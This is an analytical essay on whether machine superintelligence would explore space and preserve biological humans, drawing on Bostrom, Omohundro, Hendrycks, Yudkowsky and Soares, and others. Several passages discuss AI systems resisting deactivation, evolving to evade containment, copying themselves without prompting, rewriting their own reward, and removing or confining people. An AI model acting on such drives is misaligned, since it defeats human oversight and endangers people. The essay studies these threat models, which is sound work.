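# Would machine intelligence explore the universe, and would it keep humans?

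## The two questions and the terms they need

Post-biological intelligence is intelligence that runs on machines rather than living tissue. Engineers might design it from scratch, or it might descend from human minds copied into computers. A program that writes its own improved successors would qualify, as would a working software copy of a human brain, but a person with a pacemaker would not. Such intelligence may one day have the leading role in the civilisation that began on Earth. If it does, the two questions are whether the machines would explore the universe and whether biological humans would still exist among them.

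Whether a machine intelligence would explore the universe does not settle whether it would keep humans, and the words "explore" and "keep" can each mean several quite different things. People who are hopeful about the outcome sometimes answer both questions with one argument, which could be right: a curious machine would want to understand everything, and it would keep humans because they are among the most interesting things around.

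### Where the questions came from

The debate is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, that people were creating their own successors. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined scientists who mechanise their bodies, move into space and leave the Earth as a human zoo. MacGowan and Ordway warned in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) that a society which builds highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being controlled by them. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) a "postbiological" world in which our artificial offspring have replaced humanity. The historian of science Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, extended the forecast to the whole universe, on the principle that any culture able to improve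 its intelligence will do so.

For most of that time nobody was building such machines, but several companies are now trying to. OpenAI, which makes some of the most capable AI systems, commits in its charter to trying to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

### Four possible futures

Since each question can go either way, there are four combinations.

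In his essay *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), the novelist Arthur C. Clarke imagines machines that both explore and keep humans. He pictures perhaps a million people, most of them nomads, on a planet that has largely gone back to wilderness. The machines have their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit, and the two societies deal with each other often but lightly. In the long run the machines may leave for the galaxy in search of new frontiers, which would put people in charge of the Solar System again.

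Four years after *Mind Children*, Moravec (1992) described exploration without humans in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. Robots spread through space and turn the matter they occupy into computers. Some human minds move into the computers too, but simulating their bodies uses resources and puts them at a disadvantage in a competitive economy, so they replace themselves piece by piece until nothing human is left. Biological people appear in this future only as memories that the machines occasionally replay.

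Butler's letter supplies a world that keeps humans and explores nothing. Humans stand to the machines as horses and dogs stand to humans, and the machines treat them well because they need people to build, feed and repair them. The machines themselves live in "perpetual calm". Butler gives them no ambition and no wants, and nothing in the letter sends them anywhere. (The letter is at least half satire. It ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.)

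In the remaining case, machines neither explore nor keep humans. An example can be built from *The Superintelligent Will*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) mentions a machine whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose people keep disturbing the beach. Suppose also that the machine gives very little weight to the distant future, which Bostrom lists among the reasons a powerful machine might never develop some technology. The machine then removes the people so that it can keep counting, and it has no reason to design a spacecraft.

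All four futures are logically possible, so a yes to one question does not settle the other. The answers could still tend to go together in practice. A machine that wants as much matter as it can get has a reason to send out spacecraft and to take apart whatever is on Earth, including people. Clarke's machines want frontiers, and their wish to travel takes them away from humans. Whether exploration is good or bad for humans therefore depends on what the machines want.

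### Goals and intelligence

An agent's final goal is something it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If a machine's final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, acquiring more computers is an instrumental goal. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. An eighteenth-century navigator wanted to know the positions of the stars in order to find a ship's longitude, while an amateur astronomer may simply want to know them.

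Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an agent's intelligence reveals very little about its final goals. For example, a machine that plans far better than any human could put all of its skill into counting grains of sand.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is much narrower than wisdom. The word "almost" in the thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system doesn't have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

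The narrow definition helps Bostrom answer the most natural objection, which is that if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understands them feels moved to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would end up with good goals whatever it started with. Bostrom can grant both suppositions, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths, or it might grasp them and have other desires strong enough to override them. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes this faculty may feel that Bostrom is no longer talking about intelligence. But the narrow sense is the useful one for predicting what a machine would do, since skill at planning is enough for it to have large effects. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a more limited version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with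 essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist in our universe.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity, benevolence and a taste for refined culture among the values we cannot assume a superintelligence will have, but he allows that designers might deliberately build a machine that has them. A machine that began as a copy of a human mind might also inherit human curiosity, if copying and any later enhancement did not corrupt it. So we cannot conclude that a machine will be curious because it is intelligent, or that it won't be because it is a machine.

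### Three meanings of "exploring the universe"

A machine can spread through space simply to gather resources, and Bostrom argues that many machines would. His argument begins with the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. A machine that can make one can reach a large part of the observable universe with a single successful launch. Expansion is then worthwhile even for a machine whose goals concern only its home planet, because it could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that plan the planet's future better, or defences that guard it. The result would be a roughly spherical frontier that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. The argument may not hold if rival machines have already claimed the territory or if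 the technology takes too many resources. Otherwise, it applies to a very wide range of final goals, and it doesn't require the machine to have any interest in what it finds except as raw material.

Learning in order to serve another goal is a different activity. A paperclip-making machine that surveys asteroids for iron is learning about the universe, and it may learn a lot of physics if that helps it build better factories. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to want many kinds of information as a means to their goals. But on the standard way of valuing information, a fact that could never affect the machine's decisions has no value to it. How far the machine explores therefore depends on how much of the universe is relevant to its decisions.

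Another possible motive is learning for its own sake, which is what most people mean when they call a machine curious. Bernal expected something similar of humanity's mechanised descendants, whose machinery would serve discovery instead of production. The physicist Freeman Dyson guessed that a mind spread through the whole cosmos would seek knowledge. The novelist Olaf Stapledon had earlier guessed that it would be an artist whose works are entire universes. John Horgan compares the two guesses in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* and prefers Dyson's. These are guesses, and Horgan calls the whole genre "scientific theology", but they show that even people who take a vast and lasting mind for granted disagree about whether it would want knowledge most.

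All of these machines could send probes to other stars, so a distant astronomer might not be able to tell them apart, but they would act differently on arrival. Suppose a probe reaches a system with a large, barren moon and a small planet where unfamiliar bacteria live. A machine that only gathers resources starts with whichever body has more usable matter. A machine that learns for a purpose studies the bacteria only if their chemistry might help it. A machine that learns for its own sake studies them regardless, though it may well destroy them in the process, because it can want to know about something without wanting it to survive.

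Expansion alone therefore doesn't support the hopeful argument about curious machines. The machine must also value learning for its own sake or have a use for facts about humans. Expansion is the easiest kind of exploration to predict because predicting it requires few assumptions about what the machine wants, and for the same reason it offers humans the least protection.

### Four ways of keeping humans

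"Keeping humans" could mean any of the following:

- a stored record, such as genomes, brain scans and libraries, with nobody alive
- a running digital copy, in which simulated people think and act
- a confined population of living people, whose numbers, movements or surroundings the machines control
- a free population of living people, who control those things for themselves

Biological humans would still exist only if a living population remained, whether confined or free. Arguments for keeping humans often start from a reason that something less than a living population would satisfy.

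Suppose the machines' reason for keeping humans is that they want to know about humanity's past. A good record may be all they need. A running copy would add something if, as is plausible, some facts about people show up only when people act. Keeping living bodies is harder to justify, because a copy could take up far less matter. Moravec estimates that a human being and their immediate surroundings would take up about 10^18 bits, so a city of a million people would need about 10^24. If a hundred atoms can store one bit, as he supposes, the whole city fits into about 10^26 atoms, fewer than a single human body contains. The estimate leaves out the energy needed to run the simulation. Even so, a machine interested only in information would have a reason to keep living people only if it thought the copy left out something that matters.

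The conclusion that a machine would keep humans free, rather than confined, needs a further premise. A machine might worry that captivity would distort the behaviour it wants to observe, but it could hide the captivity from the humans, as the keepers do in Bernal's zoo. It would have a more direct reason to leave humans free if it cared about what they want, but being curious about humans does not imply caring about that.

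Some arguments do not involve the record or the copy. Butler's machines keep people for their labour, which a record cannot supply. That reason no longer applies once machines can reproduce and repair themselves, as he partly admits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject both usefulness and concern as grounds for hope. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, their replies repeatedly make two points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. If the efficiency point is correct, it counts against keeping people as research subjects as well as workers.

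The line between confined and free is hard to draw. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares a superintelligence to physics. People obey physical law in every detail, yet physics does not coerce their will, so a superintelligence could in principle shape the world and still leave weaker minds to make their own decisions. Humanity might then live extremely well within whatever share of resources the machines had allotted to it. Such people could be called free because of the choices they make within their share, but by the definition above they are confined if they have no say in its size. Even the people in Clarke's Playboy essay, who look like the clearest example of a free population, are in an uncertain position. Clarke remarks that if the machines came to regard more than a million humans as an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, and he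 says only that he hopes it will not be necessary.

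## The argument from evolution and competition

If intelligence can serve almost any goal, we cannot predict from a machine's intelligence whether it will explore, but we might learn more by considering competition. If machines that stop learning lose out to machines that continue, those that survive into the distant future will be the ones that kept learning, whatever their designers intended. In 2003 Dick used reasoning of this kind to argue that most of the intelligence in the universe is probably already post-biological.

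### Why most intelligence might be post-biological

Dick first estimates how old other civilisations could be. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and he assumes that the first Sun-like stars formed within roughly its first billion years. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, as it may have on Earth, the first intelligent species would have appeared about seven and a half billion years ago. In our galaxy, the first would have appeared four to five billion years ago.

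Our own civilisation, the only known example, shows that one with radio can last at least a hundred years. An impact large enough to end a civilisation might happen every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions of years. But a civilisation that learned to prevent such disasters, or settled in space, could in principle last for billions of years.

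It could become unrecognisable in far less time. The human brain has kept the same size and structure for about 100,000 years, while culture has changed enormously. To predict the direction of cultural change, Dick proposes an Intelligence Principle, according to which the central force behind cultural evolution is "the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence", and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that passes up the chance does so "at its own peril". As a precedent, he says that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted the other hominids because of its larger brain. He expects the improvement to lead eventually to machine intelligence, because the structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can achieve.

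He dates the change from the start of a civilisation's computer age, which on Earth nearly coincided with the start of radio. A civilisation is biological until 100 years after that start. Between 100 and 1,000 years it mixes biology and machinery, with cyborgs and genetically engineered people, and after 1,000 years it is post-biological. On this scale humanity is near the end of the first stage.

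Dick then estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological, because if the biological stage lasts about 1,000 years and a civilisation lasts about a billion, that stage takes up one millionth of the civilisation's history.

Even if 99 civilisations in 100 perish at the age of 1,000, the survivors still outnumber the biological civilisations by about ten thousand to one, because each survivor lasts a million times as long. The survivors' lifespan matters much more than the number of early deaths. If no civilisation outlives the impacts that come every 300,000 years, the biological share rises to about one in 300. The estimate fails altogether if the survivors remain biological, a possibility that only the Intelligence Principle excludes.

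Dick defines a post-biological universe as one in which the majority of intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. He could not require this of all intelligent life, since humans are biological. Biological beings may therefore remain even if he is right. His figure of one in a million refers to civilisations, and he does not estimate how many biological individuals might go on living inside the machine ones.

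### Whether the machines would study biological cultures

Dick infers that the machines would constantly try to learn more about emerging cultures, much as anthropologists study human origins, because each culture might develop its science and mathematics in a unique way. He expects the machines to be more interested in receiving our signals than in sending any. The futurist Allen Tough had already gone further in *Post-biological Implications for SETI* (2002), suggesting that very intelligent machines would probably explore the universe with probes, monitor other cultures, and perhaps help and teach the young ones.

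This would be good news on both questions, but it doesn't follow easily from the Intelligence Principle. The principle is based on the idea that knowledge gives its owner an advantage, and it is hard to see what advantage a billion-year-old machine would gain from finding out how a young species discovered calculus. It might want early warning of a future rival, but that would be a reason to suppress the species as well as to watch it. Dick accepts that how the machines would use their knowledge depends on their values, and he mentions Fred Saberhagen's fictional Berserkers, machines programmed to seek out life and destroy it.

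### Problems with the Intelligence Principle

Dick concedes that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, so he extrapolates from current trends. In *The Postbiological Universe* (2006), he again describes cultural evolution as poorly understood even on Earth and its outcome as unpredictable.

A defender can reply that we can sometimes predict the results of selection without knowing the details. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out that people predicted eclipses long before they understood gravity. Natural selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Genes are not required, so ideas, web browsers and AI systems can all meet these conditions. This is a fair reply,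 but the conditions imply only that some variants will spread, not that the intelligent ones will, and bacteria have spread very well without intelligence.

Earth is also a single case, and its civilisation has not yet handed over to machines. The best reply is to drop the claim about the whole universe, which is harder to believe because we have found no sign of other civilisations, and keep the claim about Earth. To predict our own future, we need to know whether the competitive pressure exists here, not how other civilisations developed. Companies and governments are already competing to build more capable AI.

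A more serious problem for the hopeful view of exploration is that selection favours useful knowledge, which need not involve curiosity. Hendrycks lists features that could help an AI system spread, including being useful to its users, merely appearing useful, resisting deactivation, and being able to acquire strategic information. The list does not include curiosity for its own sake. As a small example, the philosopher Maarten Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them any harder to control. The programs also haven't developed curiosity about anything besides chess.

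Yet evolution did make humans curious, and one plausible reason is that an animal cannot know which facts will turn out to matter. A young crow that pokes at everything will find food that a less curious one would miss. Machines entering an unfamiliar galaxy might be in the same position. This is a good reason to expect them to investigate many things, but a weaker reason to expect them to value knowledge for its own sake. A machine that can estimate the value of information can explore when that is useful and stop when it isn't, which would give it an advantage over a rival that kept collecting useless facts.

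Finally, the competition might end. A single system that had defeated or absorbed all its rivals could stop learning without suffering for it. Hendrycks thinks that many AI systems are more likely than one, since they will probably spread gradually and different users will want specialised versions. Even a system with no rivals would have to delegate, and its subordinates might develop conflicting goals. Distance would make this worse, because a copy sent to a star 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer to any question and have to make its own decisions in the meantime.

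But selection requires variation, and a machine can check its copies against the original. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Simon Friederich mention that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of mutation, which makes them at best a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. A dominant system could try to prevent competition by copying itself without mutation too. Hendrycks agrees that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart natural selection. So competition may well continue, but it isn't guaranteed.

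### What continued competition would mean for humans

Hendrycks argues that natural selection among AIs would probably be bad for humans. He claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safeguards that people put in place. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, and this doesn't require malice. For example, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better, and its owners' competitors will tend to copy it.

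Humans would be poor competitors in such a world. Hendrycks conservatively estimates that computer hardware runs a million times faster than neurons. At that speed, a machine would do 11 days' worth of human thinking every second. It can also copy itself exactly, while humans need about twenty years to raise and educate a new adult.

Selection sometimes produces altruism, and Hendrycks considers whether the known mechanisms would protect humans. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer; people rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. The relatedness of humans and machines is close to zero, so even an enormous benefit to us would not justify a small loss to them. Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but a mixed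 group would have to outperform a group of machines alone. Humans might at first improve the mixed group's decisions by adding variety, but he suggests that they would later be like toddlers on a jury with adults.

The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded by Hendrycks's argument. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, given that evolutionary biology and economics have many.

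Slightly slower growth can become decisive if the competition lasts long enough. In a simple model, two lineages of machines start out equal in number, but one multiplies by a factor that is 1% smaller in each generation because it looks after humans. After *n* generations, the ratio of the caring lineage to the other is 0.99^*n*, which is about 0.37 after 100 generations and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

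But as long as there is unclaimed matter, the caring lineage can keep growing even as its share falls, and its humans can live well. They are in danger once the matter runs out and the other lineage begins to take what the caring one has. The result also changes if other machines punish any lineage that abandons its humans, and the punishment takes away more than the 1% that the lineage saves. Hendrycks discusses such an arrangement, in which cooperative AIs band together to restrain the rest.

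Hendrycks's argument also does not imply that humans must die out. He compares the position we could end up in to that of tigers and gorillas, whose survival now depends entirely on people. Gorillas still exist, but people decide how much forest they get, which makes them a confined population by the definitions used earlier.

### Who does the selecting

The main philosophical reply to Hendrycks is that people can guide selection. Lewontin's conditions also hold when a breeder decides which animals reproduce, and Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient. They think AI is domesticated in this sense, since people decide which systems to develop and release. Competition between companies therefore need not produce selfish machines. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, because an army could breed them to kill. Boudry and Friederich agree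 with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if highly intelligent AIs were to "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels similarly distinguish between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but they are much less confident that AI will stay in the safer breeder scenario. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that people breed animals for traits that don't affect human control, but will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which narrows the cognitive gap that makes control possible. They add that any imperfect containment will select for systems that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting.

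In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that today's systems have only narrow, programmed goals. He also argues that evolutionary history is less alarming than it sounds, because arms races rarely end in permanent victory and parasites almost never wipe out their hosts.

Much of this dispute concerns a period in which humans still choose which AIs to copy. Once machines hold most of the intelligence, humans can't count on making that choice. The comparison with parasites also becomes less reassuring, because a parasite needs its host, while a self-sufficient machine would not need humans. A closer precedent may be the extinction of large animals by humans in the late Pleistocene, which Boudry treats as an exception. He argues that feral AIs, unlike those humans, would have to compete with domesticated ones. That competition would protect humans only if the domesticated AIs were strong enough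 to win and remained domesticated afterwards.

Humans and machines might also stop being competitors. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers transitions in which a new, higher-level unit of selection emerges, as when two microbes merged to produce the first complex cells. Humans could survive as part of such a unit, but competition would preserve it only while it did better than machines on their own.

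Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligent machines could plan their own evolution according to explicit criteria, in which case blind selection would not determine what they became. The machines could decide, for example, that all their descendants must protect humans. This is the part of the reply that applies best to the distant future. But foresight doesn't end competition. A machine that expects a less scrupulous rival to overtake it may deliberately give up its own scruples, unless the two can reach an agreement and enforce it.

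## Knowledge as a means and knowledge as an end

If machines can plan their own development, how much they learn will depend on their goals. Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to learn about the world. But once more facts would no longer help it achieve that goal, it has a reason to keep learning only if it also values knowledge for its own sake.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to learn

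In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that such a robot has reason to acquire more computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors. Whoever reaches a resource first can use it for longer and keep others away. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro expects systems with all sorts of goals to explore space and to try to be first in each region. He also expects them to gather information by trading, spying, breaking in and building better sensors.

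Bostrom's version of the idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Knowledge belongs with better thinking, because well-informed decisions tend to turn out better. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) likewise includes a better model of the world among the things an AI would have an incentive to acquire, whatever its goals.

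Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull. He remarks that most adults in modern societies have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. Similarly, a machine might learn about the universe because it has good reasons to, without having a drive to do so.

An agent that values knowledge only as a means might also stop learning early. If it has reliable expert advice, it may not need much knowledge of its own, and knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

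*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, uses humans as a test case. If AIs could have any motivation that a human has, then humans should show the drives Omohundro predicts, but people don't often try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. Part of the reason is that learning takes up years of a short life. But the human case also shows that an agent can have a reason to do something and not act on it. Omohundro answers that a machine able to redesign itself would treat each irrationality as something to fix, so its behaviour would come closer to his predictions as it became more capable. That seems plausible for a machine that already plans fairly well, but less so for one whose goals are as muddled as ours.

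### What a piece of information is worth

The standard way to decide how much to learn is information value theory, which *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) traces to work by Howard in 1966. The value of a piece of information is the result an agent can expect if it makes the best decision with the information, minus the result it can expect if it makes the best decision without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines this as a difference between two expected performances, which we can write out as

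VoI = E_s[ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is what the agent might observe, and *U* is how much the agent values the outcome. In the first term, the agent sees *s* and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it must pick a single action without seeing *s*.

Suppose a star system has a 10% chance of holding material worth 100 units to a machine, and settling there uses resources worth 20. If the machine settles without a survey, the material is worth 10 on average, so it loses 10 and would do better to stay at home and get nothing. With a perfect survey, the machine would know whether the material was there and settle only if it was. It would then gain 80 one time in ten, or 8 on average. Since it would otherwise stay at home and get 0, the survey is worth 8, and the machine should send a probe to do it if that uses resources worth less than 8.

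If the chance is only 1%, the survey is worth 0.8, and a probe costing 1 stays at home. The same thing happens when the machine is nearly sure that the material is there:

| Chance of material | Settling blind | Best choice without a survey | Best choice with a perfect survey | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −19 | 0 (stay) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 (stay) | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 (either) | 16 | 16 |
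| 50% | 30 | 30 (settle) | 40 | 10 |
| 96% | 76 | 76 (settle) | 76.8 | 0.8 |

The survey is worth most when the chance is 20%, because going and staying then have the same expected value. A probe costing 1 is worth sending when the chance is between 1.25% and 95%. Outside that range, the machine doesn't survey the system, however strange it is.

A survey can also be worth nothing even if it teaches the machine a good deal. Suppose the probe always detects the material when it is there, but also gives a false alarm in half of all barren systems. An alarm then raises the chance that the material is there from 10% to about 18%. Settling breaks even at 20%, so the machine stays at home whatever the result.

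General knowledge does much better on this measure than knowledge of particular places. If 1,000 star systems formed from the same cloud, so that either all of them have the material or none do, surveying one is worth 800 even at a 1% chance that they have it, because the result guides 1,000 decisions. A machine with a practical goal may therefore put great effort into physics and little into studying what lives on any given planet.

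Bostrom notes that the value of information is never negative in the idealised model. The model assumes that knowledge has no value in itself and that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. A machine that valued knowledge as a final goal would place extra value on every survey, so it might send the probe at 1% after all.

### Whether calculation can replace curiosity

Many useful discoveries began when someone looked into an oddity for no particular reason. It is hard to see how a machine could quantify benefits that nobody can foresee, so one might expect any sufficiently clever machine to give itself a love of discovery.

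Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online material for their book. They accept that a mind with no interest in investigating new things would do badly, but they think enjoying investigation is only one of many ways to get it done. In their example, a person might dig up a patch of odd-looking dirt out of curiosity and find treasure. But human curiosity is selective. We get very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, mildly curious about discoloured ground, and not at all curious about finding our hands still attached in the morning. Evolution shaped these reactions because investigating some kinds of oddity was useful more often than investigating others. A machine could go through the history of lucky discoveries, estimate the same odds, and adopt a policy of always checking the squawk and checking the dirt when doing so takes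 little effort.

The machine's policy might well be better. Students are often bored by the mathematical explanation of lightning, although it has far more practical value than stories about Thor, and people can spend whole evenings on useless puzzles.

Calculation of this kind already works on a small scale. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a rule for deciding when to ask a user for clarification. The rule weighs the expected benefit of the answer against the burden on the user. They tested it on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points where the burden of asking was high.

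But calculation also uses resources, and *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* criticises earlier work on routing tasks between AI models for ignoring this. A machine that met a billion oddities could not work out the value of investigating each one, so it would probably use rough rules such as "look into anything strange if doing so takes few resources". An outside observer might find this hard to distinguish from curiosity until the rule stopped being useful and the machine dropped it.

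Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine would not necessarily make itself curious just because curiosity is enjoyable. They imagine a machine that wants to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. If someone suggested that it become a mind that pursues happiness, it could correctly predict that its future self would be happy and never want to change back, but also that this self would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. Because it judges the change by the number of cubes, it would refuse, and it would refuse to become curious for the same reason. A person would likewise refuse a pill that caused an obsession with titanium cubes, even knowing that they would be glad of it afterwards.

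This applies the goal-preservation argument. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that an agent will probably do less to achieve its current final goals if it changes them. Bostrom allows several exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, or to satisfy their preferences about what it wants. So a machine might make itself curious if it lived among powerful agents who preferred curious partners, but somebody else would have to value curiosity first.

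Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of exploration without curiosity, imagining a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it uses a million years and a whole galaxy to try every plausible cheesecake, never making the same one twice. It also investigates any technology with the slightest chance of helping. When further improvements become negligible, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

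With a billion galaxies to fill, an improvement of 0.1% is worth as much as a million galaxies, so it is reasonable to use one galaxy to find it. This machine does far more research than humanity ever has, but it still leaves almost everything it owns unexplored. It never gets bored, because nothing in its goals makes repetition undesirable.

### Whether a machine would switch off its own goals

The titanium-cube argument assumes that a machine would protect its goals, but *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) argues that a designed machine would change them. The paper's example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The machine gets 100 points if the tiles are in order and loses one point for each step, so the best possible score from two moves away is 98. If the machine can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every position scores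 infinity, it does so, because infinity is more than 98. It then has no reason to move a tile again.

Menezes thinks that this applies to any designed superintelligence, since by definition it could get around any protection a human devised. It would then stop all activity, including exploration. He makes an exception for machines that evolve, because evolution favours those that persist. A designed machine might also start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite itself. He therefore concludes, paradoxically, that a designed machine is more dangerous when its goals are better protected.

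Omohundro had already answered the main argument in a 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot will have some internal register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can skip the chess and increase the number, but changing the register achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games. Similarly, a machine deciding whether to rewrite the puzzle's scoring rule is still using the original rule. A step spent on rewriting leaves the tiles out of order and scores −1 under that rule, much worse than 98. Menezes gets his result by taking the infinity from the new rule and the 98 from the old one.

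The reply works only for machines whose goals concern the outside world. Training might produce a machine whose goal is a high number in its own memory, and that machine would have little use for chess. But it might not become inert straight away. If its goal were to keep the number high for a long time, it would have to secure its power supply and learn about anything that might interrupt that supply.

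### How knowledge could still become a final goal

Even if machines don't drift towards curiosity by themselves, they might acquire it by reasoning, by accident during training, or from their designers.

Some moral realists think that reason alone can show an agent what is worth wanting, and knowledge is a natural candidate. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* associates this view with Kant and contrasts it with Hume's view that learning can show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. It then describes how the goals of very different machines could converge. All of them would want knowledge as a means. In trying to understand the universe properly, they might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and might then abandon their old goals.

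But this purpose need not be the pursuit of knowledge. The machines might explore until they found their purpose and then turn to something else. Reason would make them permanently curious only if knowledge were among the things truly worth wanting, and the machines recognized this and acted on it. On Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, a very intelligent machine might fail to recognize this or act on it. The article itself warns that the purpose might have no place for humans, so even machines designed to be friendly could set us aside.

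If a machine protects its goals and foresees that a discovery would change them, its present goals give it a reason not to make that discovery. The usual result that information never has negative value doesn't apply here, because it assumes that learning changes only an agent's beliefs. A discovery would therefore change such a machine's goals only if the machine didn't foresee the change.

Tegmark describes how an AI's goal could change even if there are no moral truths. In his example, people build an AI to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but as its science improves, it discovers that there are no souls. Its goal is now meaningless, so it can't use that goal to choose a new one. Tegmark adds that people often change their goals as they grow wiser, and that there is no evidence that this stops above some level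 of intelligence. These points leave a gap in the goal-preservation argument, but they give no particular reason to expect the new goal to be curiosity.

Training could turn a useful habit into a value more easily. Tegmark gives humans as a precedent. No brain could work out how every action would affect its number of descendants, so evolution gave us rough preferences that usually helped, such as a liking for sweet food and sex. We act on these preferences even when they don't serve their original function, which is why we have diet soda and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded for exploring during training might similarly develop its own instincts and desires about finding things out.

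They expect these to differ from human curiosity, and the difference could matter a great deal. A taste for novelty that began as a way to do well in training might be satisfied by an endless supply of computer-generated puzzles, much as diet soda satisfies a taste for sugar. A machine with that taste would value something like discovery for its own sake but might never study the universe.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if the AI values curiosity as a means to other goals. If it values discovery itself, though, their titanium-cube argument implies it would refuse, because a less curious successor would make fewer of the discoveries it wants. They allow for this by distinguishing the drive from the mental machinery that endorses it. The goals a machine happens to have when it first becomes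 able to rewrite itself could therefore last a very long time.

Designers can also aim for curiosity deliberately, and researchers have been rewarding machines for it since the early 1990s. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, recount how the first versions rewarded a machine for encountering surprises. Such a machine can get stuck watching random static, which is always surprising, a flaw known as the "noisy TV problem". Later versions reward the machine for getting better at prediction, which it can't do with static. A recent system called AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and rewards experiments that change the answer. Elon Musk has said that his company xAI aims to build a curious AI.

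Rewarding a behaviour does not guarantee that the machine will value it, as evolution shows. But a goal concerning knowledge may be easier to specify than most. Tegmark thinks that few goals would stay well defined as a machine's understanding of physics improved, and human welfare isn't clearly one of them. His short list of candidates includes the ability to predict the future, and theorists have defined knowledge-seeking agents mathematically. If he is right, people might learn to build a machine that wants to understand the universe before they can build one that cares about them. He sees no reason to think that any goal on his list would guarantee humanity's survival.

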